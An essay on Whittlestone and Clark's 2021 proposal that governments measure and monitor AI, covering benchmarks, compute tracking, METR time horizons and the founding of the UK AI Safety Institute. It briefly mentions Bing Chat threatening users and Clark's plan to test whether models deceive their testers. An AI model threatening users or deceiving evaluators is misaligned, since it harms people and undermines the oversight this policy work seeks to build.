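# Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark's proposal that governments monitor AI development

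## The 2021 paper and its argument

In the August 2021 working paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, AI policy specialists Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems, AI research and the effects of both on society. They argued that new AI products kept surprising officials largely because officials had no regular supply of facts about the field. The monitoring they proposed resembles the way governments already collect statistics on prices or road traffic.

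Whittlestone was a senior research associate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) when it announced her paper with Clark on 31 August. She had studied mathematics and philosophy, earned a doctorate in behavioural science and, according to CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), advised UK government departments on their use of data and evidence. That December the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, appointed her Head of AI Policy, and she started the following March. GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* page lists Hobbs as the think tank's Director of AI Policy, so she may since have handed that work on.

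Clark was a technology journalist, then policy director of OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He also co-chaired the steering committee of the AI Index, Stanford University's compilation of statistics on AI, and returned to the case for government measurement in a handbook chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023). He is now Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to publish what it learns about AI's effects. One of the paper's two authors therefore came from a company whose products governments would be measuring. TIME reports that Whittlestone herself is concerned that so many people in AI safety and governance work in industry and face conflicts of interest.

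### The problem of timing

Companies could deploy AI systems with serious potential for harm in mostly unregulated markets, Whittlestone and Clark wrote, and governments could not examine those systems closely enough to govern them. They gave four recent cases:

- Private firms such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition quickly and widely.
- Techniques for editing and faking video, or "deepfakes", had improved.
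- Image and language systems already in use showed harmful biases.
- Recommendation algorithms on YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms were, in the authors' view, radicalising people, and were becoming more effective and more opaque.

To explain why governments fall behind, Whittlestone and Clark cite David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the origin of the "Collingridge dilemma". Early in a technology's life it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the effects to say which course is wrong. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). He did not think the dilemma insurmountable, and favoured forms of governance that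 adapt as evidence comes in. Legal scholars use a related term, the "pacing problem", for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

The dilemma can be seen as a problem of timing. Officials need months or years to respond after they notice a problem, and they fail if the technology becomes entrenched before they finish. Monitoring can help them notice sooner, but it does not shorten the time a parliament takes to pass a law. It therefore helps only when the warning leaves enough time to respond before the technology is entrenched.

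### The steps of the argument

The case for monitoring runs roughly as follows:

1. AI surprises governments because they lack detailed and timely information about it.
2. Much of that information already exists in public, because the AI field publishes papers, test scores and datasets as a matter of course.
3. Progress is partly predictable, because the technologies that will affect society next are in research now.
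4. A government that collects this information continuously can therefore act earlier, and often with lighter tools than regulation.

Governments in 2021 mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too ad hoc and slow. They accepted that a panel is sometimes the best method, for instance in a field where very little is known. But officials often cannot tell that a subject needs a panel unless somebody is already tracking it. Other parts of government rely on data. Economic managers use inflation figures, infrastructure planners use traffic data, and during the COVID-19 pandemic basic medical data on citizens directly informed policy.

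Whittlestone and Clark's claim that the facts are already public was reasonable in 2021, but it has held up worse than their other claims. They could point to standard image-recognition scores, measures of the quality of synthetic pictures, fairness tests and many freely available research papers. But developers were already becoming more guarded. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, observe that the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, and that disclosure has since become limited and selective. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Anthropic now advertises this gap in public information as a strength of Clark's own institute, which it describes as having "access to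 information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess".

On predictability, Whittlestone and Clark note that the technologies causing trouble in 2021 had been in research and development for well over a decade. They also mention Moore's law, which let policymakers plan around the price of computing years ahead, and "scaling laws", which relate an AI system's performance to the resources used to train it. These points concern what systems will be able to do, and it is harder to foresee what people will do with them. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) write in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that impacts are hard to anticipate, "especially for transformative technologies".

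Facial recognition is a case where monitoring might have let governments act earlier and with milder measures. A government that followed the research would have seen image-recognition scores rising and a growing number of papers on unfair results. Many of those papers traced the unfairness to the make-up of the training data. The government could then have paid for more diverse datasets, or for audits before the systems went on sale, neither of which needs new legislation. This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, but it depends on someone in government reading those papers and having money to act on them.

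### Measurement and monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces "our (expected) uncertainty about something", a definition they take from Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*. Under this broad definition, even a rough count of how many hospitals use a diagnostic system is a measurement if officials previously had no idea of the number. The word "expected" allows for a surprising result that leaves people less sure than before, as long as they could expect to end up knowing more when they chose to look.

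Monitoring means repeating the same measurement over time, so that governments can see changes and use them in making policy. A minister who sees speech recognition scores rise for five years, for example, might conclude that commercial use is close, which would be hard to judge from a single score. A government with several such series can also compare trends, which Whittlestone and Clark call "meta-monitoring". If AI tools for attacking computer systems were developing much faster than tools for defending them, a government might decide to fund defensive tools. Whittlestone and Clark would apply these methods both to systems already in use and to capabilities still in research.

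### Why inside government

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of this work themselves, and gave three reasons. First, measurement is more likely to meet policy needs if the people doing it work close to policymakers and government sets the objectives. Second, the work would train public servants who can analyse advanced technology, advise other departments and deal with companies and universities on better terms. Third, a government that owns its tools can use them for new questions as they arise, and depends less on outsiders.

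All three stem from a worry about regulatory capture. The European Union had just proposed an AI law that would require "conformity assessments", or checks that high-risk systems meet the rules. Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments took no part in setting the standards for those checks, companies would in effect "mark their own work".

Whittlestone and Clark expected a hybrid model to succeed, in which officials choose the questions and keep the core infrastructure (the combined datasets, search tools and indexes), while universities and companies do some of the work under contract or grant. A cheap version would fund extra projects in agencies that already do something similar, while an ambitious one would create a new team or even a new department. The proposal also allows for bodies at arm's length from government, such as the UK's National Physical Laboratory or MITRE in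 the United States.

Some projects already tracked AI. The AI Index, which Clark had helped to run, compared countries on research and other measures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, kept a database of national AI policies at its AI Policy Observatory. Whittlestone and Clark objected to relying on such projects for two reasons. The organisations hosting them tend to lack a government's access to national data, and cannot induce local companies and laboratories to produce data that does not yet exist. Some projects might also be short-lived, especially those tied to a single think tank or company. The second objection never applied well to the OECD, whose observatory was still publishing in December 2026. The first is stronger, since an outside tracker can compile only what others choose to release.

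Whittlestone and Clark warn in particular against a "measurement body" that does not quite connect to the right parts of government and does not quite produce the information that particular decisions need. They recommend starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a stated policy need and to named officials who want the answer. That is sensible advice, but it is in tension with the aim of early warning, because officials ask for figures on problems they already have and no department is looking out for an unfamiliar danger.

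### Whether information is the bottleneck

The argument is most open to objection at its first step. A government can know about a harm and leave it alone, because no law allows it to act or because nobody in office wants to. In the comparison with inflation, the figures shape policy because central banks have the power to set interest rates and a mandate to use it. If the same figures went to no one with that power, they would be just as accurate but much less useful. A measurement can improve a decision only if some possible result would change what the decision-maker does.

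Whittlestone's later work attributes less of the pacing problem to missing information. Clarke and Whittlestone list four causes. Two concern knowledge: developers know more than governments do, and the effects of new technology are hard to foresee. The other two are that technology companies can attract the best people by paying far higher salaries, and that interest groups lobby to protect arrangements that benefit them. Better statistics do not address lobbying, and the pay gap makes it harder to hire the in-house experts whom the 2021 proposal calls for.

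Britain in 2026 is a fair test because its government runs an institute that evaluates advanced AI models, and so should be among the better informed. That September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which covers two of the four problems from 2021: sexualised deepfakes and the scanning of people's faces in public without their consent. The committee complained that AI systems are opaque and that people often do not know when one has affected them. But it also called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI. Those gaps remained after five years of publicity about both problems.

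The position on the most advanced models is similar. A lawyer interviewed in Breese's *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026) said UK law contained "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law and a shortage of computing infrastructure already prevent anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. The lawyer thought Narayan was overstating the law. Narayan also put the country's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, although the government's own estimate for autumn 2024 was already 1.6, a small example of a minister not using a figure his government holds.

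Incentives also hinder cooperation between companies and between countries. In September 2026 Clark told NPR that slowing AI down is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026), meaning that each party might accept restraint if the others did, but none wants to go first. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on global AI governance, makes the related point that those with power over AI hold different kinds of it and may have little incentive to use them towards a common end. Monitoring can help because parties are more willing to hold back when they can check that others are doing so, but they would still have to reach an agreement themselves.

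Whittlestone and Clark's partial answer is that information also brings influence. A government that measures AI systems gains a say in what the field measures and how. It can publish rankings, for example of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, so that buyers can compare products and companies have a reason to compete. There is some evidence that this works without legal compulsion. After an academic audit in 2018 found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, IBM updated its system to reduce the bias.

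That kind of influence works best where everyone agrees on what a good score is and the company would be embarrassed by a bad one. A perfectly unbiased face-recognition system would top the ranking but could still scan people without their consent, which was the committee's objection in 2026.

Making knowledge the first task also risks giving opponents of regulation a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues document how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay rules for years, and they see the same pattern in recent debates on AI. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a 2026 post on the OECD observatory's blog, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments either act on limited information or risk waiting for proof that arrives too late. They name the information asymmetry between policymakers and industry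 as one of its causes, so the problem Whittlestone and Clark identified persists. But they advise governments to act under uncertainty by making society less vulnerable, without waiting for reliable forecasts.

Casper and colleagues offer the best way to reconcile the two positions. They separate rules on what developers may do with AI from procedural rules, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt procedural rules quickly, because they produce the evidence. What officials learn may then persuade them to go further. But these duties need legislation, so a government short of legal power will also be short of information. Of 15 evidence-gathering measures that Casper and colleagues checked in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United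 Kingdom had one, its institute.

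## What governments would measure and what the results can show

The table below sets out the main measurements that Whittlestone and Clark propose.

| Measurement | Data that go in | What comes out | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tests | A product bought as any customer would buy it, and a labelled test set | Error rates, split by group of people or by setting | Whether the product meets the rules, or which one to buy |
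| Paper counts (bibliometric analysis) | Topics, authors, institutions and dates of research papers | Growth by topic and country | Which research to fund, and which countries to work with |
| Benchmark tracking | Published scores on standard tests | Rate of improvement | When to prepare for commercial use |
| Robustness tracking | Scores on an ordinary test and on a harder version | The gap between the two | Whether a technique is ready for uncontrolled settings |
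| Compute tracking | Model sizes, amounts of training data, spending on chips | Estimated computation behind each system | Which developers to watch |
| Domain assessment | Papers, competitions and expert judgement in one field | How close a capability is to practical use | Investment in health, industry or defence |

Governments could do almost all of this from outside the companies. Whittlestone and Clark specify in a footnote that officials would see only what an ordinary customer could and would not seek privileged access to internal information, except on security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about threats. This restriction made the proposal cheap and fairly uncontroversial. It works well for monitoring face recognition but poorly for the most advanced AI models.

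### Testing products: face recognition

Face recognition is the main example because researchers had already worked out how to test it. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They first needed a new test set because the existing ones had too few dark-skinned women. Government benchmarks can underrepresent the same groups as private ones. In one of the existing sets, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin.

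Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. IBM's product, the worst of those tested, misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's error rate over all the faces was 12.1%, so a buyer who saw only that average would not have known about the problem.

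The 2018 study tested IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini (2019), added Amazon and Kairos, though Whittlestone and Clark list all five companies as subjects of the original study. The comparison between the two sets of companies is some of the best evidence that public measurement changes behaviour. By August 2018 all three companies in the original study had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 34.4 percentage points to 16.7 at IBM, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii, and from 20.8 to 1.5 at Microsoft. Amazon still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos 22.5%. This was not a controlled experiment, since nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

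NIST's own study, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, followed in December 2019 and was far larger. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, mostly from US police, visa and border records. It tested whether an algorithm could tell if two photographs showed the same person, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had tested gender classification. An algorithm can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others, while false non-matches usually varied by less than a factor of three. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms, which matters to buyers. Developers chose whether to take part, and Amazon had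 not submitted its system.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted to replace occasional audits like these with continuous testing. An office would buy access to each product, run the same test set after every update and publish the results by group. Regular testing would keep the results current. A police force that still relied on the original May 2017 tests at the time of the 2018 follow-up, 15 months later, would have overestimated Microsoft's gap more than tenfold. The office would have to keep some of its photographs secret, however, or developers could tune their products to the test. Buolamwini and her colleagues did not share their set with the companies before the retest, so the improvements are more likely to be real.

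Many other concerns have no good test yet, and Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments pay to develop tests for them. For example, governments could collect recordings of regional accents to test whether speech recognition works equally well for everyone in a country.

### Counting papers

In bibliometric analysis, analysts sort a large collection of research papers by topic, count them by year, and record the authors' institutions and countries. Whittlestone and Clark cite an example from the AI Index, which used papers on arXiv, a free online repository. Computer vision accounted for 31.7% of AI papers there in 2020, and robotics and machine learning had grown fastest since 2015.

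A figure like 31.7% is not much use on its own, but it becomes more useful alongside evidence of progress. If scores in a field are rising quickly while few people work on it, extra funding may achieve a lot. If the number of papers keeps growing but scores stay flat, the field may have a specific obstacle that needs targeted funding. The same data can show which universities and companies work on a sensitive capability, such as recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras, and who collaborates with whom across borders.

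Paper counts measure how much attention researchers give a topic, but only in the work they choose to publish. A company that stops publishing its best work will appear to be doing less research when it may be doing more. That weakness was tolerable in 2021 but is serious now that the leading developers disclose so little. The counts are probably still good for comparing universities and for fields such as medical imaging, where publication remains normal.

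Some fields, such as robotics, lack good scores to set beside the counts. Robotics laboratories use different hardware in different rooms, and the machines break. Amazon ran an annual contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items off shelves and stowed them, and then dropped it. Whittlestone and Clark understood that progress had disappointed the company. They thought governments could run such contests to measure and encourage progress. They also suggested that Britain's National Health Service assess the state of AI diagnosis and release data where it would help most.

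### Accuracy and robustness on ImageNet

Researchers use ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to test whether a system can name the main object in each one. By 2021, systems' scores on this test had been rising for years. Whittlestone and Clark proposed tracking these scores alongside scores on harder variants, to see whether systems were becoming robust (able to cope with unfamiliar conditions) as fast as they were becoming accurate.

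One of these variants is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built from ordinary photographs that happen to fool image classifiers (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They downloaded photographs from public websites, discarded every one that a common classifier, ResNet-50, recognised, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs, and ResNet-50 failed on 8,925 of them. A step to vary the types of mistake reduced these to 1,452, and 80 went into the final set.

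| Test, on the same 200 kinds of object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical classifier, ordinary ImageNet photographs | 90% or more |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 with about ten times more training data, ImageNet-A | 11.4% |
| Best vision transformer (a newer design) tested, ImageNet-A | 28.2% |
| People, ImageNet-A | about 90% |

The gap for ResNet-50 is about 88 points. The researchers chose photographs that the classifier got wrong, so its 98% failure rate on them does not show how often it fails outside the laboratory. It misclassified only about 11% of the dragonfly photographs they tested, and some of those may have been mislabeled. The more informative result is that classifiers not used in the selection also failed on the chosen photographs. Systems from different laboratories therefore shared weaknesses that their ImageNet scores did not reveal, and a government could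 not have protected itself by buying from two suppliers.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that classifiers relied on colour, texture and background, for instance by associating snow with shovels. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that first locating the object and cropping the picture around it improved classification significantly, which suggests that cluttered backgrounds explain part of the difficulty. A "robustness" score on this test therefore reflects several abilities.

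*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) compares 962 classifiers and finds that 801 of them scored under 30% on ImageNet-A, a harder test set. Many classifiers with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored near zero on ImageNet-A, but above that level ImageNet-A scores caught up rapidly. An official who plotted both scores in 2019 might reasonably have concluded that accuracy was improving and robustness was not, shortly before robustness began to improve rapidly. Flat scores on a very hard test can mean that the test is too hard to register progress.

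### Compute as an early warning

Benchmarks measure what a system can do after it is built. Compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a system, can give an earlier indication of its abilities. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it trains on. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. It published neither number for GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders had to estimate the training compute from chips and spending.

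Whittlestone and Clark wanted such estimates partly for research policy. If the cost of a leading experiment rises a hundredfold, public grants have to rise too or academics will drop out. But they also wanted early warning, and for this they relied on "scaling laws". Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases:

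L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, and L is the prediction error, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. The formula assumes that developers divide additional compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Ten times more compute reduces the error by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. The formula must fail eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

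Even an 11% reduction in prediction error can make a big difference to what a model can do. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show which tasks a model is about to become reliable at. A tenfold increase might make the model competent at computer hacking, or it might only improve its poetry.

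Whittlestone and Clark overstate the evidence when they cite Kaplan and colleagues for a "direct relationship" between compute and a model's potential for benefit and harm. Kaplan and colleagues measured prediction error. How that relates to harm depends on which abilities appear, who gets access and what safeguards exist. Efficiency also improves, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and newer models improve further when they use more compute while answering. Compute is most useful for identifying which developers governments should examine more closely.

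### Six uses

Whittlestone and Clark list six uses for the measurements. Governments could test products to check compliance with regulation, publish rankings, and set standards for "assurance", the evidence that a system is safe and fair enough to use. Paper counts and benchmark scores could help them compare countries and direct research money. Tracking compute and trends in capability could provide early warning.

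These uses require very different levels of accuracy. A difference of a point or two can change a public ranking, and a company that comes last will have strong reason to dispute the method. A legal test needs a threshold that would withstand a challenge in court. Early warning requires less accuracy, because a series that is wrong by a factor of two throughout can still show that something is growing fast.

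### Tests that wear out

A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so highly that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. Clark's 2023 handbook chapter discussed how benchmarks lose relevance, and the problem has since become worse. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, on which the top score had risen from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026.

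METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid this problem with a measure that has no maximum score. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months.

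The measure has no upper limit in principle, but any particular set of tasks limits how high it can reliably go. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once models can do nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a few long tasks and on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. METR has since added longer tasks.

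Two outside analyses test how far the series can be trusted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. I expect a sensible minister would plan around the doubling time and treat "27 hours" as a rough figure.

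Replacing saturated tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A government can afford that far more easily than a university group can, so saturation strengthens the case for public funding, even though it also means each measurement stays useful for less time.

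Test questions and answers can also end up in the web text that language models learn from, so a model may score well by recalling them. Keeping tests secret prevents this but makes the results harder for others to check. Government institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, now discuss such problems in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) co-ordinates the network in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but no agreement on exactly what evaluators should share. The Canadian institute's approach is to publish the purpose and method and withhold sensitive material, such as test data on weapons or hacking.

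The network completed its first best-practice document in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's guidance on choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and running and recording the tests. Governments were still settling these basics five years after the 2021 proposal. Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model because one allowed it more attempts or better tools.

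### From scores to effects on society

Even a sound test score gives a government only part of what it wants to know. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000. If police scan 50,000 people a day, they get about 50 false alarms a day, and if they scan 100, they get about one every ten days. The harm also depends on whether an officer checks the match before stopping anyone, and the test measures neither this nor the number of people scanned. Whittlestone and Clark acknowledge, though only in a footnote, that better measures are not enough without research on how systems interact with social forces.

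The same gap appears among the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them the month before. That is a far shorter horizon than 27 hours at a similar success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a stricter threshold of 80% success and finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures from another index, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. But models probably do worse at real work than on benchmarks, because real work has unclear goals and no automatic marking.

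Some of METR's newer tasks require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So governments cannot yet expect AI to solve the shortage of good tests.

An ordinary customer also cannot see some of the most important facts. In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which directly affects how much warning governments will have of new capabilities. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions freely and discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government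 with only a customer's access, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, would have seen less than METR did. I think that part of the 2021 proposal has to be dropped for early warning about frontier models.

More access would also give institutes more to measure than they have staff for. The French member of the network suggests that evaluators first decide which decision a result will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal. Singapore's institute adds that evaluators should test the whole system people will use, including its tools and safeguards, since the underlying model may behave differently on its own. For example, a hospital choosing diagnostic software would need the whole system tested on its own patients' scans, regardless of how the model had scored elsewhere.

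## How the proposal relates to the AI safety institutes

In November 2023, just over two years after Whittlestone and Clark's paper, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced AI. Both institutes do part of what the paper recommended. British officials knew of the paper, but the document that launched the British institute does not mention it, and other events better explain when the institutes were announced.

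### Citations in 2023

The firmest evidence that the proposal influenced the British government is footnote 122 of its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The white paper set out a plan to regulate AI through existing regulators, at first without new legislation. One box describes a central team that would check whether the plan was working. Officials wrote there that "wider monitoring of the AI ecosystem as a whole" would also be valuable, and the footnote gives Whittlestone and Clark's paper as an example of what "stakeholders" had proposed. CSER, where Whittlestone had worked, reported the citation on its website.

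This is a modest endorsement. The box is about the performance of regulation, not the testing of AI models, and the white paper has 179 footnotes. The white paper's plans for a national register of AI risks and a team to watch for new trends are closer to the 2021 proposal, but the government attributed them to discussions with industry, researchers and regulators. Another footnote cites evidence on compute that Whittlestone and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience submitted to a government review in 2022. The white paper also suggested monitoring the compute used to train language models, so her later work may have mattered as much as the 2021 paper.

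The 2021 paper's influence is much clearer in *Keeping an eye on AI*, published in July 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI. *Keeping an eye on AI* takes its definitions of measurement and monitoring from the paper, with page references, and uses the same comparisons with inflation figures and COVID-19 data. It also repeats the paper's overstated claim that scaling laws show a "direct relationship" between compute and a model's effects on society.

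The Ada Lovelace Institute also urged the British government to start with small pilots that met a specific policy need. It suggested three: a national record of harms caused by AI, regular statistics on compute, and a request that developers tell the government before they begin large training runs. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport helped to pay for the research, though it did not endorse the findings. Whittlestone and Clark's ideas had therefore reached at least one partly government-funded study four months before AISI opened.

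The institute went further than the 2021 paper on access to information. It pointed to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 and argued that ministers could require developers to disclose facts such as training compute in a standard form. It also suggested a legal duty to share information with the government about systems above a certain level of risk, if companies would not do so voluntarily.

### The authors' later advocacy

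Whittlestone, Clark and their employers also argued for the proposal. Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), an April memo to Congress, proposed raising NIST's AI funding by $15 million and adding 22 posts, which would have doubled its AI staff. NIST had already requested $5 million of that money and about 11 of the posts. The memo cites the 2021 paper for the claim that the government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind the technology. The accompanying post, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), presented the idea as "shovel ready", in contrast to proposals for new agencies or a pause in AI development.

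NIST would have used some of the money to build a voluntary testbed for language models, similar to its face recognition tests. Developers could have used it to catch problems before release and compare their systems with others. Anthropic had an interest in this, since a voluntary test run by a trusted agency would reassure its customers without restricting what it could sell. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform for grading AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The announcement came three years after the memo and under a different administration, so the memo may have had little to do with it.

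Whittlestone's position on access had changed by June 2023. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone observed that developers were publishing less and might take longer to announce new capabilities. They proposed that leading companies voluntarily send reports on their largest models to the government before and during training, and before and after release. The reports would contain test results, the amount of compute, and the type and location of the chips. Ideally, officials would receive one report at least a month before training began and another at least a month before release. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that trying out a finished model could not replace the reports, because using it would not reveal some of these facts and officials would need others earlier. They estimated that a manager and two specialists could run a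 pilot.

The government already had a new team that might do such work. It had recently set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and in July Clark, in *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, offered a detailed plan for it. He wrote the essay on paternity leave, warned that it might not match Anthropic's views and thanked Whittlestone for her feedback. He ranked the possible tasks as follows:

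- P0, essential to everything else: being able to put questions to any leading model. An ordinary developer interface would be enough for about 90% of the work.
- P1, high priority: testing whether people could misuse a model, for instance in biology or hacking, and whether the model itself might behave in ways its makers did not intend, such as deceiving its testers.
- P2, worth some resources: measuring effects on society, studying what makes a test reliable, summarising the state of the field every six months and developing ideas for regulation.
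- P3, optional: giving research grants.

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark used bias as their main worked example and made tracking the field a central task, but Clark's later plan gives both a lower priority (P2). Clark reasoned that universities, think tanks and projects such as the AI Index already did this work, whereas a government could check a model's answers on weapons or hacking against classified information. He and Whittlestone had argued in 2021 that governments should not rely on such outside projects, but he seems to have concluded that a small team should begin with what only a government can do.

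Clark's staffing plan for the taskforce calls for 15 to 20 people. Six engineers would run the models, the computers and the tests, and five to ten researchers and subject experts would design new evaluations. The rest would be two project managers, a communications specialist and a full-time leader. He considered the technical staff vital because officials who cannot test a model themselves have to believe what companies tell them. He also expected companies to lobby the taskforce heavily.

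Clark warned that evaluating AI systems is hard. In hundreds of conversations with him, policymakers had often assumed that good tests already existed for fairness or for the risk of biological misuse. He thought the taskforce would help policymakers just by trying to build such tests and showing how difficult it was. The problems that METR and the government institutes have since had with their own tests confirm his warning.

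### AISI's founding document

In November 2023 the taskforce became AISI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its mission as to "minimise surprise", both in Britain and elsewhere, when AI makes fast or unforeseen progress. AISI was to have three functions:

1. Testing advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and effects on society.
2. Carrying out basic research on AI safety.
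3. Sharing information among governments, companies, researchers and the public.

The government said that AISI was not a regulator. AISI would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Clark had imagined a government letting a company release a model only after official experts had tested it, but AISI had no power to require such testing.

Much of this is close to the 2021 paper, including the hope that testing would provide an "early warning system". The founding document does not cite the paper, but that means little because the document has no footnotes. The resemblance is also weak evidence that the paper influenced AISI, because AISI's plan resembles other people's proposals too. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, a set of recommendations from 2023, argued that existing tests could not certify a model as safe, and the government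 took the same position. Several groups were working on the same problem that year and could easily have reached similar answers.

ChatGPT's release explains the timing of the UK AI Safety Institute better than the paper does. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's founding document. The government created no such institute in the 15 months between the paper and ChatGPT's release, but created one within a year of the release.

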